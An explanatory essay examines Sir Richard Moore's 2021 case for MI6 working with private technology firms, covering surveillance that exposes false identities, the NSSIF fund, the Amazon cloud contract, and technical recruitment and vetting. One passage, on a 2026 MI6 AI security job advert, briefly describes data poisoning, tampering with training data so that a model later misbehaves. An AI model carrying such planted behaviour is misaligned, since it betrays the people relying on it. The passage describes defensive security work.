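# Richard Moore on MI6 working with private technology companies to keep pace on AI

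## MI6 and its in-house technology before 2021

MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), is Britain's foreign intelligence service. It used to make most of its secret equipment itself and tell almost nobody about it. In November 2021 Sir Richard Moore, who was its chief, known as C, from October 2020 to autumn 2025, began to argue in public that MI6 could no longer build all the technology it needed and must seek help from private technology companies.

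The government did not publicly confirm that MI6 existed until 1994, according to *What we do* on the MI6 website. That year Parliament passed the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, which gives MI6 the function of obtaining information about "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands" and performing "other tasks" relating to them. The Act gives GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) the technical work of monitoring or interfering with electromagnetic and other emissions, which in practice mostly means intercepting communications, and of advising on codes and ciphers. Both agencies come under the Foreign Secretary. MI5, the domestic security service, works under the Home Secretary, according to MI5's *Resources and Links*. If a foreign defence ministry were planning an attack, GCHQ might intercept the minister's calls, MI6 might look for an aide willing to describe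 what the minister intends, and MI5 might look for the ministry's spies in London.

The aide in this example is an agent, meaning someone with access to secrets who agrees to pass them to an officer, a member of MI6's own staff. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023) called recruiting and running agents the core business of the service, something nobody else in the British government can do, and gave protecting their lives as a reason for secrecy. MI6's obligation to its agents is long, and one recruited at thirty may need protection for seventy years. Moore described a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who penetrated German military intelligence in Lisbon for MI6 in 1944. Generations of officers helped to look after her in retirement, and she died just after turning 100. Moore repatriated her ashes early in his time as C.

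### Q and the workshop

A secret service has good reason to make its own tools, because a device is likely to stay useful for longer if fewer outsiders know of it. An invisible ink, for example, endangers everyone who has used it once the enemy's postal censors learn which chemical reveals it. The 1994 Act also requires C to ensure that MI6 discloses information only as far as its functions, or a few other listed purposes, require. On a plain reading, describing an operational problem to an engineer at a private company is a disclosure that C must be able to justify.

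In 2021 Moore gave a short history of MI6's in-house technology, which Professional Security reports in *MI6 chief speaks*. He began with the chemistry behind secret writing in the service's early days, then moved to the wireless and secure speech technologies of the Second World War. Wireless let agents report without waiting for a courier, and secure speech scrambled a voice so that eavesdroppers could not understand it. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The espionage revolution*, David Omand, who ran GCHQ in the 1990s, mentions covert radio sets built into suitcases. Moore's last example was the National Cyber Force, Britain's unified cyber command, of which MI6 was a founding member. MI6 shares it with other state bodies.

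The claim that MI6 built its own technology rests mainly on Moore's word, and he had a motive to stress how closed its technology work had been, since he was announcing a change. But in the passage that HSToday reproduced, he said only that the service had relied "primarily" on its own capabilities, which leaves room for outside suppliers. MI6 has published very little about them.

Q is MI6's head of technology and innovation, named after the quartermaster who equips James Bond in the films. The post is at director general level, and Blaise Metreweli held it until her promotion to C in 2025. Q's engineers work in Q Branch and make bugging devices, among other things. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief*, a report from November 2021, dated the disclosure of a real Q section to that September, but the name was public earlier. In a December 2018 speech, *MI6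 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, Moore's predecessor Alex Younger, C from 2014 to 2020, said that people knew MI6's technical and engineering officers as "Q branch".

In Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6*, the journalist Gordon Corera writes that MI6 staff prided themselves on their skill with people and felt able to leave the technical side to GCHQ or their own technology branch. For most of the service's history that was reasonable, because an officer needed nerve and equipment from the workshop but did not need to understand how a database works. Mansfield Cumming, who founded MI6 in 1909, used to meet agents himself in a toupée and false moustache, with a fake passport.

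### What data did to the false passport

Cumming's method worked because a border guard had little to check. The guard compared a document with a face, asked a question or two, and probably forgot the encounter by evening. This was still true when Younger joined in 1991. In The Record's *Former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger on why "intelligence is fundamental"* (2021), he recalled that nobody was then in a position to second-guess an officer's story, whereas now everything an officer does is "essentially auditable".

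American officials call this condition ubiquitous technical surveillance. The FBI defines it as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to "things, events, or locations", and sorts the data into five kinds: images and physical sightings, signals from phones and other devices, financial records, travel records, and online traces. The US DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) gives this definition and reports that some people in the FBI and the CIA call the threat "existential".

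For example, suppose an MI6 officer flies into the capital of a hostile country, posing as a marketing consultant called Anna Reed.

When an officer travels under the false name Anna Reed, a machine at the border reads the chip in her passport, which may hold her face and fingerprints, and a camera or iris scanner checks that her body matches. On a first visit the machine may well let her through, because the face is her own and only the name is false. But the border database now links her iris to Anna Reed. If she returns next year under another name, or if the same system scanned her ten years ago when she came as a student under her real one, the computer will find one body with two names. A better forgery does not help, because the passport itself may be flawless. Schneier (2012), in *Biometric Passports Make it Harder for Undercover CIA Officers*, passed on a report that Dubai, Jordan,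 India and many European Union points of entry were already using iris scanners, and that a trip under a false name could leave a field operative with a desk job at headquarters.

Next, someone at the security service types her cover name, Anna Reed, into a search engine. The Strategist's *How digital identities challenge traditional espionage* (2025) points out that a simple search exposes a traveller who has no online profile. A consultant of thirty-eight ought to have left some trace: an old employer's staff page, a conference photograph, a few social media posts. MI6 can invent these things, but the accounts may all date from the same spring, or none of her supposed colleagues may have heard of her. Her real life is online too, perhaps in a friend's wedding pictures, where face-matching software can find her under her real name.

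Then she goes out into the city. Surveillance used to require a team of people on foot and in cars, and a trained officer could hope to notice them and abandon the meeting. Fixed cameras with facial recognition can track her without anyone following her, so she has nobody to spot. Engelsberg Ideas' *How private intelligence companies became the new spymasters* puts the number of cameras in the world at more than one billion. Her phone also reports its location. If she leaves it in the hotel, the missing signal is unusual for a visiting consultant, and the software looks for unusual behaviour. Omand writes that every step an officer takes in hostile territory risks generating data that the other side can classify as anomalous and mark for investigation.

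Finally, Anna Reed meets her agent at a café. The agent can also be tracked by face and phone. Nobody may be watching that afternoon, and Reed may fly home safely. But if the recordings survive, an investigator who comes to suspect either of them years later can search for everyone that person met. The agent, who still lives there, would then be in danger, even though Reed would be out of reach.

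The inspector general's auditors describe a real case that ended the same way, though it involved no false identity. In 2018 someone connected to a Mexican drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people entering and leaving the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI attaché. He then used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and locations, and used the city's cameras to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate, and in some instances kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses. The account began with one informant, and it concerns the FBI rather than MI6, which publishes no such cases. Still, if a cartel could do this with a hired hacker, a state that owns the cameras and the border database is much better placed to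 do it.

Technology now favours the spycatcher, after favouring the spy for most of a century. In *Technology is Making Life Harder for Spies*, Schneier suggests this is because information technology tends to add power in proportion to the power someone already has. A good phone makes a lone officer more capable, but an organisation that can compel records from airlines, banks and telephone companies gains far more.

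Human spying has become harder, but it is not necessarily finished. NBC News reported one former CIA officer's view that the agency's traditional human intelligence model cannot survive the digital age, but described it as an outlier. Nearly all his current and former colleagues agreed only that the work had become dramatically more complicated. According to Corera, biometrics, cameras and data collection make it much harder, and sometimes nearly impossible, for officers to meet people under the kind of cover they once used. The same data also lets officers profile a possible recruit from a distance, and even make contact, while spending less time at diplomatic cocktail parties. Q Branch could once supply most of a false identity as an object, such as a passport with the right stamps. Much of that identity now consists of records held by foreign governments and private companies, which must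 stay consistent with one another for years.

### Younger's "fourth generation espionage"

Younger set out much of this diagnosis while he was still C, in a speech at the University of St Andrews that was only his second in public in four years. The phrase "fourth generation espionage" comes from his rough division of MI6's history into four periods: the World Wars, the Cold War, the period of international terrorism and other cross-border threats, and the present period of what he called hybrid threats. These are cyber attacks, disinformation and disguised military force that stop short of open war. His example was Russia's use of a military-grade chemical weapon in Salisbury earlier that year. For this fourth period, he wanted to combine the service's traditional human skills with faster innovation, new partnerships and a more varied staff.

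Younger said that bulk data (very large datasets, most of whose entries concern people of no intelligence interest) and machine learning (software that finds patterns from examples) were "a golden opportunity" for MI6 if used lawfully. He also said the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional operating methods of a secret service. Both can be true, because the same transparency exposes every country's spies. Younger observed that this transparency had helped embarrass the GRU, Russian military intelligence, after Salisbury, and that it was a serious challenge if others turned it on Britain. He did not detail how this exposure works. He applied "existential" only to operating methods, and said the human intelligence role itself would never fundamentally change.

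Moore looked for remedies both inside and outside MI6. Cyber had become its fastest-growing directorate, and he wanted recruits with more technical skill "in the best traditions of Q". Through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that invests in technology companies, MI6 was also "for the first time" pursuing a completely different type of partnership with technology innovators and giving private firms and academics a larger role.

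Moore's predecessor, Younger, had made much of Moore's November 2021 argument in 2018. Younger said that data threatened the service's methods, that hostile states were exploiting new technology inventively, and that part of the answer was to work with private firms through the same fund. Moore told his audience that the partnerships with the technology community were what was new, but Younger had already announced them.

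Younger said that MI6 had to innovate faster than its opponents, but he did not say that it lacked the resources to do so alone. Moore said that the service could not match the scale of the global technology industry and should not try. Younger came close to saying this after he retired. In a 2021 interview, some months before Moore's speech, he said that the days of Bletchley Park, where wartime codebreakers worked "behind the wire", were over and that the really important solutions lay beyond the security fence. The intelligence company Recorded Future, which published the interview, had just announced that he was joining its board, so he was not a disinterested advocate of the private sector. Moore used the same image on BBC radio, where he said that the model of "boffins behind the wire" no longer worked for MI6, according to LBC's *MI6 chief* (2021).

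Younger and Moore also focused on different opponents and technologies. The text of Younger's 2018 speech names Russia repeatedly but never mentions China, whereas Moore worried about running agents in cities full of Chinese-made surveillance equipment. Moore listed artificial intelligence first among the technologies that Britain's adversaries were spending money to master. Younger mentioned it by name only twice in his speech, once when he insisted that spies would still need human sources and once in a compliment to the university.

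## The November 2021 speech and the case for outside help

Moore gave the speech, *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*, on 30 November 2021 to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. It was his first public speech as C, and he spent much of it on what he called the "big four" threats: China, Russia, Iran and international terrorism. A summary of the same title by the trade body techUK describes technology as the setting in which MI6 had to deal with all four.

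In the passage HSToday reproduced, Moore said that there were no longer any analogue intelligence operations. He said officers had to stay invisible to the other side, which required data, tools for working with it and, "most important", people who could turn it into an understanding of human beings. In the extracts LBC carried, he also cited unnamed "assessments" that the next ten years might bring more technological progress than the last century, a forecast too vague to check.

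Moore wanted outsiders to help with "mission problems", his term for operational difficulties that MI6 needs technology to solve. For example, MI6 would want to test Anna Reed's false identity with face-matching software before she flies.

### Two versions of one sentence

Journalists had parts of the speech before Moore delivered it, so two versions of its best-known sentence were published. In the advance extract, printed by Malay Mail (2021) and the BBC, he was to say "We cannot hope to replicate the global tech industry", followed by "so we must tap into it". The Independent introduced the same words with "is expected to say". HSToday quoted him afterwards as saying that MI6 "cannot match the scale and resources of the global tech industry", so it "shouldn't try" and should "seek their help". Computer Weekly's *MI6 will ‘open up’ to tech firms to innovate faster than adversaries* and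 Silicon UK's *MI6 Boss Calls For Greater Co-operation With Tech Sector* give almost the same wording as HSToday. Both versions come directly before the same sentence about the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, so the second very probably replaced the first.

The change may just be a speechwriter's polish, but the two versions differ in meaning. A service can tap into an industry by buying its products without the seller knowing who the customer is, but to seek help it has to tell somebody what the problem is. In the delivered version, Moore also gave the industry's scale and resources as a reason, and said the service had decided to stop competing with it.

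### The argument in steps

Without the references to James Bond, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Britain's adversaries are investing heavily in AI, quantum computing (machines that use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster) and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things).
2. An intelligence service must be at the front of what is technologically possible.
3. MI6 cannot match the scale and resources of the technology industry.
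4. So MI6 must work with people outside it.

Moore gave no figures for the adversaries' spending in the passages that HSToday reproduced. Few people would dispute the claim where China is concerned, but the technologies are not equally relevant to MI6. AI helps a hostile state pick Anna Reed out of a crowd, but it is much less clear what synthetic biology has to do with running an agent. On BBC radio that morning, Moore had given a narrower and better reason, which does not depend on what anyone spends on quantum computers. He said authoritarian governments were acquiring surveillance technology and "smart cities", which made it harder to recruit and run agents, and MI6 could not stay ahead of this using only its own staff.

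Being at the front of a technology can mean inventing it or being among the first to use it well. MI6 developed wireless equipment for secret work in the Second World War, but it had not invented radio. A service of its size has no hope of leading on invention in most fields, even with partners. Moore's conclusion follows much more easily if he meant early use, because an early user needs to know the inventors.

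Computer Weekly quoted Moore's aim for MI6 as "to enable us to innovate faster than our adversaries", so the rival was Russian or Chinese intelligence, not Google. But those services can also turn to private companies. On the radio, Moore suggested that free societies could get "entrepreneurial animal spirits" going in a way that authoritarian regimes perhaps could not. His case depends on this more than he acknowledged, because working with industry gives Britain no lead if China does it equally well. He was right to say "perhaps", since his own officers had to evade so much Chinese-made surveillance equipment.

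### The difference in money

MI6's budget is secret. The government publishes only a combined figure for MI6, MI5 and GCHQ, so any comparison that uses it overstates what MI6 has. The three agencies spent £3.99 billion in the year to March 2022, according to the UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2021-22* (2022). They spent £5.21 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025). This is a rise of 31 per cent before inflation.

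Alphabet, the parent company of Google, had capital spending of $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, a broker's summary. Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as data centres and excludes most of a researcher's salary. The three agencies, which report their capital spending separately, spent £1.39 billion, or about $1.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Alphabet therefore invested around fifty times as much as the agencies combined, and about thirteen times their entire budget, including officers' pay. It planned to roughly double its capital spending in 2026, to between $175 billion and $185 billion.

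The gap was smaller when Moore spoke, because the rush to build data centres for AI came later. But even if Alphabet had invested only a quarter as much in 2021 as it did in 2025, its investment would still have been well over ten times the agencies' 2021 capital budget of £919 million.

Moore was therefore right about scale, at least for technology whose quality depends on it. Training a leading AI model takes more computing than any plausible increase in MI6's budget would pay for. Scale matters much less for a transmitter that fits inside the heel of a shoe. Alphabet has no commercial reason to make one, and a few good engineers with a workshop may be enough.

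### Other ways to get the technology

Even if MI6 cannot match the industry, its chief does not have to say so at a think tank, because the service could buy what it needs quietly. A contractor with an inconspicuous name could order the face-matching software, and the supplier would never learn that MI6 was using it to look for Anna Reed before a foreign security service did. This is sensible for finished products, and Moore's argument does not rule it out.

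Quiet buying fails when the product does not exist yet, because engineers need to know what a tool must do before they can build it. Saj Huq, director of innovation at Plexal, a London hub for cyber start-ups, made a similar point in a comment printed with Professional Security's report of the speech. He argued that start-ups needed "insights, feedback and data" from government and large companies to build what the country needed most. Huq had an interest in the matter, since Plexal was already working with a government programme for start-ups. He was discussing how to defend networks, but his point applies to spying too. Moore also wanted to reach people whose organisations "wouldn't normally work with national security", and they are unlikely to offer help unless MI6 asks for it publicly.

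The agencies MI6 could lean on instead had the same difficulty, even though GCHQ has far more engineers and mathematicians and the CIA has far more money. The investment fund that Moore named serves GCHQ and MI5 as well as MI6, and Computer Weekly took its existence as a tacit admission that the state bodies that pioneered encryption could no longer keep pace with private companies on their own. GCHQ's director at the time, Jeremy Fleming, wanted government to support companies that could provide critical technologies and to pool resources with like-minded countries, according to Imperial College London's *GCHQ Director*. In an advance extract of his speech, published by LBC, Moore promised help from the technology community with MI6's biggest problems "and those of MI5 and GCHQ".

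Britain modelled its fund on In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. If the CIA, even with American resources, looks to start-ups for technology, then by borrowing from the CIA, MI6 would often get start-ups' products anyway, but later and on American terms.

Hiring the engineers is a better alternative, and Moore, who had ranked talent above data and tools, wanted to do that too. But the whole staff of all three agencies cost £1.20 billion in 2021-22, which leaves little for outbidding technology companies. An engineer who does leave Google for MI6 brings a good deal of knowledge but loses access to Google's data centres, data and staff, and after a few years that knowledge is out of date. Hiring does, however, give MI6 people who can tell whether an outside company's product is any good.

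Moore said that MI6 could not do it "all" in-house, but he never proposed that it stop developing its own technology. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, Moore (2025) still counted "our brilliant in-house technologists" among the sources of new technology, alongside universities, start-ups and big companies. His premises support a division of labour. Outsiders can improve face-matching software without ever hearing of Anna Reed, while MI6 keeps the list of faces and runs the searches itself. But MI6 has the same reason to keep a new way for an agent to send a message in-house as it had with invisible ink, however large the technology industry grows.

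### "More open to stay secret"

Moore told his audience that MI6 must become "more open to stay secret", which he called a paradox. The openness and the secrecy would apply to different things. MI6 needs new tools to keep an agent's name secret in a city full of cameras, and it has to talk to outside engineers to get them. The engineers have to know that MI6 wants their help and roughly what for, but not who the agent is.

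Moore gave a clearer example in his last speech as C, in September 2025, when he announced that MI6 had opened Silent Courier. People abroad could use this portal on the dark web (a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach and that hides its users' identities) to offer MI6 information. MI6 had to publicise the portal before a Russian official, for example, could use it in secret.

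In that speech Moore explained the phrase in much the same way. He said MI6 had to go on modernising to keep its agents' identities and methods secret, and that it needed partners to do so, especially in technology. In 2021 he had used the phrase more loosely. ThePrint's *UK’s MI6 to be ‘more open to stay secret’, says chief* reports him telling the institute that speaking in public was part of how MI6 held itself to account in a democracy, and that changing threats also called for more openness. He added that its future workforce had to be as diverse as the population it served. These reasons are separate from the need for technology partners, since MI6 could speak more openly to the public without working closely with start-ups, and vice versa.

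Dan Lomas took up the democratic reason a week after the speech in *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London think tank. (Moore later recalled coining the phrase at RUSI, but RUSI's caption puts the speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies.) Lomas welcomed the agencies' new voice. Ministers used to speak for them, which he thought had become risky because so few people trusted ministers. In a 2019 Hansard Society survey, only 33 per cent had confidence in the government. In a more recent YouGov poll, 58 per cent had a great deal of or some trust in the intelligence agencies, while 23 per cent had not much or none.

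Lomas also reported that the public had little idea what the agencies did. This is a problem for his case, because the polling shows that people trusted the agencies, but not whether knowing more would make them trust the agencies more or less. He acknowledged that publicity can go wrong. MI6 had tried to attract technical recruits with a website called GeeksLikeYou, full of references to Star Wars and video games. A TikTok user asked "Which boomer signed off on this?" in a video mocking the site, and the video went viral.

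Lomas also wanted red lines, and he endorsed Moore's "unbreakable principle" that MI6 never reveals who its agents are. That principle is easy to state and nobody in the debate opposes it. Deciding what to share about mission problems is harder, because they are more sensitive than what MI6 makes public but less sensitive than an agent's name. If MI6 tells a company that it needs to know how conspicuous a switched-off phone is in a particular city, it reveals something about where its officers work and what worries them.

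### The risk of leaks

On the day of the speech, before Moore spoke, the BBC warned that partnership with people outside the closed world of career spies brings an inherent risk "of leaks or worse", however thoroughly MI6 vets them. It added that Britain's enemies would notice the change and might find "interesting opportunities" in it, but allowed that MI6 might have no other choice.

Moore himself strengthened the objection when he warned in the same speech that Chinese intelligence services were running large-scale operations against Britain, and that their targets included people in industry and in research of interest to the Chinese state. An AI start-up might fit that description even before MI6 approached it. Working with MI6 would make it a more attractive target, and it is unlikely to guard its offices or computers as well as MI6 does.

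Working alone also puts agents at risk. If MI6 cannot defeat surveillance cameras, a hostile state may identify MI6's agents without anyone having leaked anything. Excluding outsiders does not prevent leaks either, since Kim Philby and George Blake, who betrayed MI6 to the Soviet Union, were both its own officers. This weakens the idea that secrets are safe if they stay inside MI6, but the objection still stands, because a partner's employees would add to the number of people within MI6 who might already talk.

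MI6 can often describe a problem so broadly that a leak would do little harm. The investment fund's public list of priorities, which Computer Weekly summarised, includes hiding identifying information about people and moving data between places without detection. A Russian officer probably knew already that British spies want to do these things, and so would learn little from the list.

But the broader the description, the less it helps the engineer. A company that knows only that somebody wants to hide people's identities may build a product that works very well for banks but is useless at a border. To get something that works for Anna Reed, MI6 would have to tell the company which kind of scanner she will face, and perhaps in which country. Each of these details would also help an enemy with a source inside the company. Moore's case shows that MI6 should accept some of this risk. As reported,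 he did not explain how much MI6 should tell a company or who would decide.

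## Investment, contracts and recruitment under Moore, 2021 to 2025

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) already offered a partial answer to how much to tell a company. When it invests through a venture capital firm, officials vet the firm's senior staff and discuss technology with them. A start-up can therefore take government money without its staff learning how intelligence officers might use its product.

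### The investment fund

The Chancellor announced the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) in the autumn budget of 2017. The British Business Bank, the government's development bank for smaller businesses, invited the first applications in September 2018, with £85 million to invest (British Business Bank, 2018). Its guidance for applicants traces the idea for the fund to a Treasury consultation on "patient capital", meaning money that investors leave in a company for years (British Business Bank, 2020). Young British firms had trouble raising such money, and some sold themselves to bigger companies before maturing.

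The fund therefore has both to help British companies grow and to get technology to the agencies sooner. It tries to do this by backing "dual-use" technology, such as face-matching software, which has a commercial market as well as a national security use.

In-Q-Tel, the model for NSSIF, buys shares in start-ups and also pays them to adapt their products for American intelligence agencies. NSSIF does much the same. The British Business Bank's web page *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* describes research and development programmes in which selected companies test and adapt their technology with the people who will use it. These programmes probably matter more to MI6 than the shares do, because a shareholder can make a profit without ever receiving a working tool.

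A venture capital firm applies to the Bank for NSSIF money. The Bank's investment team assesses the firm as a business, while officials run security checks on at least two of its senior staff and judge whether the firm understands the technology. Under the 2020 guidance, the firm must satisfy both the Bank and the government, and it has no right to know why if it fails the government's checks. Once the Bank has invested, the firm puts the money into start-ups and shares technical information with officials through an advisory panel. NSSIF's *Partners* lists sixteen such firms.

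The fund also buys shares in start-ups directly where it sees a strong strategic case. It does this through a government company, according to British Technology Investments' *About us*. It usually takes a minority stake in one of a start-up's first funding rounds and lets another investor lead. This keeps some commercial discipline, since a private investor must also decide to invest.

In 2021 NSSIF published twelve priority areas. Computer Weekly found that they included ways to hide identities and move data undetected, as well as tools for recording sound and video, tracking financial information and inferring human behaviour "at scale". NSSIF's *Our priorities* now has four broad themes: AI and data; quantum technology, semiconductors and advanced computing; space and communications; and emerging technology. AI and data account for much of the demand from the fund's government customers.

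By the time of Moore's speech, the fund had backed companies including Hazy, Element and Codility. Hazy made synthetic data, invented records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. An agency could give these records to outside engineers to test their software on, without sharing its real files. Element made a secure messaging service for organisations, and Codility let employers test programmers online before hiring them. Any of the three products could be as useful to MI6 as to a bank.

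### From an investment to a possible use

One of the fund's more recent investments was in Duality Technologies, which sells software for working with data while they stay encrypted, partly by a method called fully homomorphic encryption. The investment is an example of how much an outsider can find out about whether a product reaches MI6.

As a simplified example of homomorphic encryption, suppose someone wants a stranger to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She multiplies both by a secret number, 7, and gives the stranger 21 and 35. The stranger adds them and returns 56, which she divides by 7 to get 8. Anyone could break this code in minutes, but real homomorphic encryption allows much more complicated calculations on data that the stranger cannot feasibly decode.

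MI6 could use homomorphic encryption to check whether someone who has offered to become an agent appears in an allied service's files, without revealing the person's name to the ally. MI6 would send the name in encrypted form, the ally's computer would search for it without decrypting it, and only MI6 could read the answer.

Whether MI6 does this is secret. NSSIF announced that Duality was moving its technology into production with "national security and defence customers", and Duality's chief executive, Alon Kaufman, spoke of supporting "government departments", but neither named any. Duality was already moving into production when NSSIF announced the investment, so the fund was not solely responsible for any use that followed.

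Companies that supply the armed forces are easier to follow. NSSIF joined a $40 million funding round for Greenjets, a British aerospace business, after the Ministry of Defence had chosen the company to develop a cheap drone interceptor. The customer and the product are both public, though the interceptor has little to do with recruiting agents. Much of the fund's portfolio is likewise in satellites, drones and quantum hardware.

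### What the fund spends

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) told Parliament that the National Security Strategic Investment Fund had committed £14.9 million for investments in 2024-25. In a later answer, Narayan (2026) said the fund had directly bought £8.6 million of shares that year. The difference may be money for venture capital firms, or money promised but not yet paid.

Even the larger figure is less than 0.3 per cent of what MI6, MI5 and GCHQ together spent that year, and the fund's investments also serve defence. That is a small sum for what Moore called a sea-change in the way MI6 works, though it may leave out the development contracts, which could be worth more to MI6.

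The sum is due to grow. Narayan said in December 2025 that the fund would have up to £330 million over the four financial years from 2026-27, an average of up to about £82 million a year. That is nearly as much each year as the fund had at its launch.

Spending is a poor measure of success, because a start-up can take the money and grow without making anything MI6 officers use. Private investors' enthusiasm is no better, since it shows only that they expect a profit. A more useful measure would be how many products from NSSIF's companies went into operational use, and how long each took. MI6 could not publish much of this without telling its opponents what to look for. The public list of companies is also incomplete, as Narayan said only that NSSIF publishes details of "many" of them.

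### Open challenges and universities

His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which builds technology for British national security bodies, sets technical challenges and invites outside firms to propose solutions. This is a sensible way to look for a product that nobody has made yet. HMGCC's engineers know what the agencies need, so they can turn an operational problem into a technical one before outsiders see it. For example, a challenge to make a small battery last longer in the cold need not mention that an agent will be carrying the device.

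Moore mentioned universities in his September 2025 speech to compliment British research, not to announce an agreement with any particular laboratory. The investment fund is more directly connected to universities, because its partners include Cambridge Innovation Capital and Northern Gritstone, which both back companies that grow out of university research. If they help a physicist start a company, it may end up in a portfolio that officials follow closely, even if the physicist has never dealt with MI6.

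### The Amazon contract

Much more money appears to have gone to Amazon. By the time Moore spoke, the three agencies had signed a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing arm, to store top-secret material and run software on it. The Financial Times reported the deal, citing four people familiar with the discussions, and The Irish Times also ran the report as *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* (2021). Industry experts estimated the contract's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. Even the low end comes to £50 million a year, more than three times what NSSIF committed for investments in 2024-25.

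GCHQ championed the contract, and MI5 and MI6 were to share the system, which was meant to increase the use of data analytics and AI. For example, speech recognition software could pick a particular voice out of hours of intercepted recordings and translate it. Officers overseas could share data more easily, and each agency could search the others' databases faster. Ciaran Martin, a former head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, said the agencies would get information from huge amounts of data in minutes instead of weeks or months.

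The shared searches might be most useful to an MI6 officer preparing to meet a possible agent. If GCHQ recorded that person three years ago boasting to a colleague about fooling the British, the officer needs to know before the meeting.

The contract supports Moore's argument about scale better than any of the start-ups do. GCHQ first wanted a British supplier, according to two people familiar with the deal, but found none with the scale or capabilities it needed. The CIA had made a similar choice eight years earlier, when it signed a $600 million cloud contract with AWS on behalf of the American intelligence agencies.

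RUSI's *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud* called the move a significant shift from the traditional reliance on in-house systems, and raised concerns about oversight and about suppliers based abroad. Gus Hosein, who ran the campaign group Privacy International, objected that the government had agreed the partnership in secret, and said Parliament, regulators and the public needed to know much more about it.

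People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the data would stay in Britain and that Amazon would have no access to them. Martin thought the agencies could manage the risk if they understood the technology and the supplier came from a reliable country. This is a fairly good answer to the fear that Amazon might read the files, but a weaker one to the problem of dependence. After several years the agencies would have built their software and habits around one company's system, so leaving would be slow and expensive.

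GCHQ would not discuss its suppliers, and AWS declined to comment. But when MI6 advertised for an AI security specialist in 2026, it asked for experience that might include cloud AI services, "particularly within AWS environments". This suggests that MI6 uses AWS or expects to.

### The appeal to technologists

Moore wanted MI6 to recruit engineers as well as buy from them. In a podcast interview with The Economist after his first speech, he discussed attracting entrepreneurial people by revealing more of MI6's plans and difficulties. He had apologised for the old rules that barred gay people from the service. He also wanted "to be the last chief selected from an all male, white, straight shortlist", and his successor, Metreweli, is a woman.

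The title "Q" was useful publicity for MI6 because the only British intelligence technologist most people can name is the fictional Q. Few other employers can advertise that a real member of staff holds a title known from fiction.

Moore told The Economist that intelligence was still fundamentally about building a relationship with another person, and that he needed officers who could win the trust of people taking significant risks. He did not want technologists to replace traditional spies. But MI6 needed technologists to build the false identities that got officers to their meetings, and it was competing for them with employers that could offer higher pay and make fewer demands.

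### The terms on offer

MI6's job advert *AI Security Architect* (2026) appeared in May, about eight months after Moore left. The successful applicant will design the protection for MI6's AI systems. The work includes checking where a model came from and guarding against poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. MI6 needs someone in this role even more if it buys models from outside.

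The starting salary is £74,624. Recruits also receive an allowance of £6,251 once they have completed a minimum term and MI6 has confirmed their skills. This is good pay by most British standards, but large AI companies often pay experienced engineers several times as much once shares are included. MI6 also doesn't seem to pay extra for AI skills. The salary and allowance total £80,875, the same as the starting London pay in MI6's *Technical Risk Adviser*, an undated advert for someone to advise operational teams on the risks of their equipment.

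The AI security architect must also work in central London and can never work from home, because staff cannot take files home. MI6 does offer part-time and compressed hours. Applicants must be British citizens, though they may hold a second nationality. This rule alone excludes many of the people MI6 might want, while London's AI companies can hire from anywhere in the world.

MI6 tells applicants for the technical risk post that the process may take six to nine months, including vetting, and advises them to keep their current job until they have a final offer. It gives the same warning for a software post whose applicants must show that they can review code written by AI. Someone who applies in January might start in September, and AI companies will probably have released better models by then. MI6 also tells applicants to discuss the application only with a partner or close relative, so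 they cannot use it to negotiate a pay rise with their current employer or ask a colleague for advice.

For the technical risk post, MI6 accepts only people who gained their experience in national security or intelligence. This requirement is reasonable because the job involves judging whether a device might get an agent killed. But it excludes talented start-up engineers without that background, the sort of people Moore said he wanted to reach.

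Pay is probably the hardest of these terms to change, because MI6 could not match a large AI company's offer without paying some engineers far more than its chief. MI6 may do better recruiting people who already have enough money, or who would rather protect an agent than improve an advertising system. The waiting time is probably easier to reduce, since nobody benefits from slow forms or lost emails.

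### Vetting and a disputed refusal

Everyone who works for MI6 must pass Developed Vetting, the most thorough British security check. Vetting officers look at a candidate's finances, criminal record and any MI5 files, and ask about family, relationships, politics, travel and internet use. They look for dishonesty and for anything a foreign service could use to blackmail the candidate. Few private employers would ask this much, but MI6 has good reason to, given what a recruit could betray.

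The process has also been slow for reasons unrelated to security. Computer Weekly's *Tech specialist files legal claim after being refused security clearance* cites a 2023 National Audit Office report, which found that United Kingdom Security Vetting, the government's vetting body, met its 95-day target for Developed Vetting in only 7 per cent of cases. The vetting body was using an unreliable computer system it had first wanted to abandon in 2018. The government replied that it had made significant improvements and that in February 2025 over 97 per cent of all clearances met "agreed timelines". But that figure covers every level of clearance, including much simpler checks, so Developed Vetting may have improved by less.

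The article is mainly about a software engineer whom Computer Weekly calls RP. RP had passed Developed Vetting for an MI6 job in 2009 but decided not to take the job. In April 2024 RP applied for a senior technology post at MI6's headquarters, and MI6 offered RP the post in June, subject to vetting. The vetting interview took place on 4 October, after RP had repeatedly asked about progress. In a letter of 29 October, RP was refused clearance and told that national security prevented any explanation.

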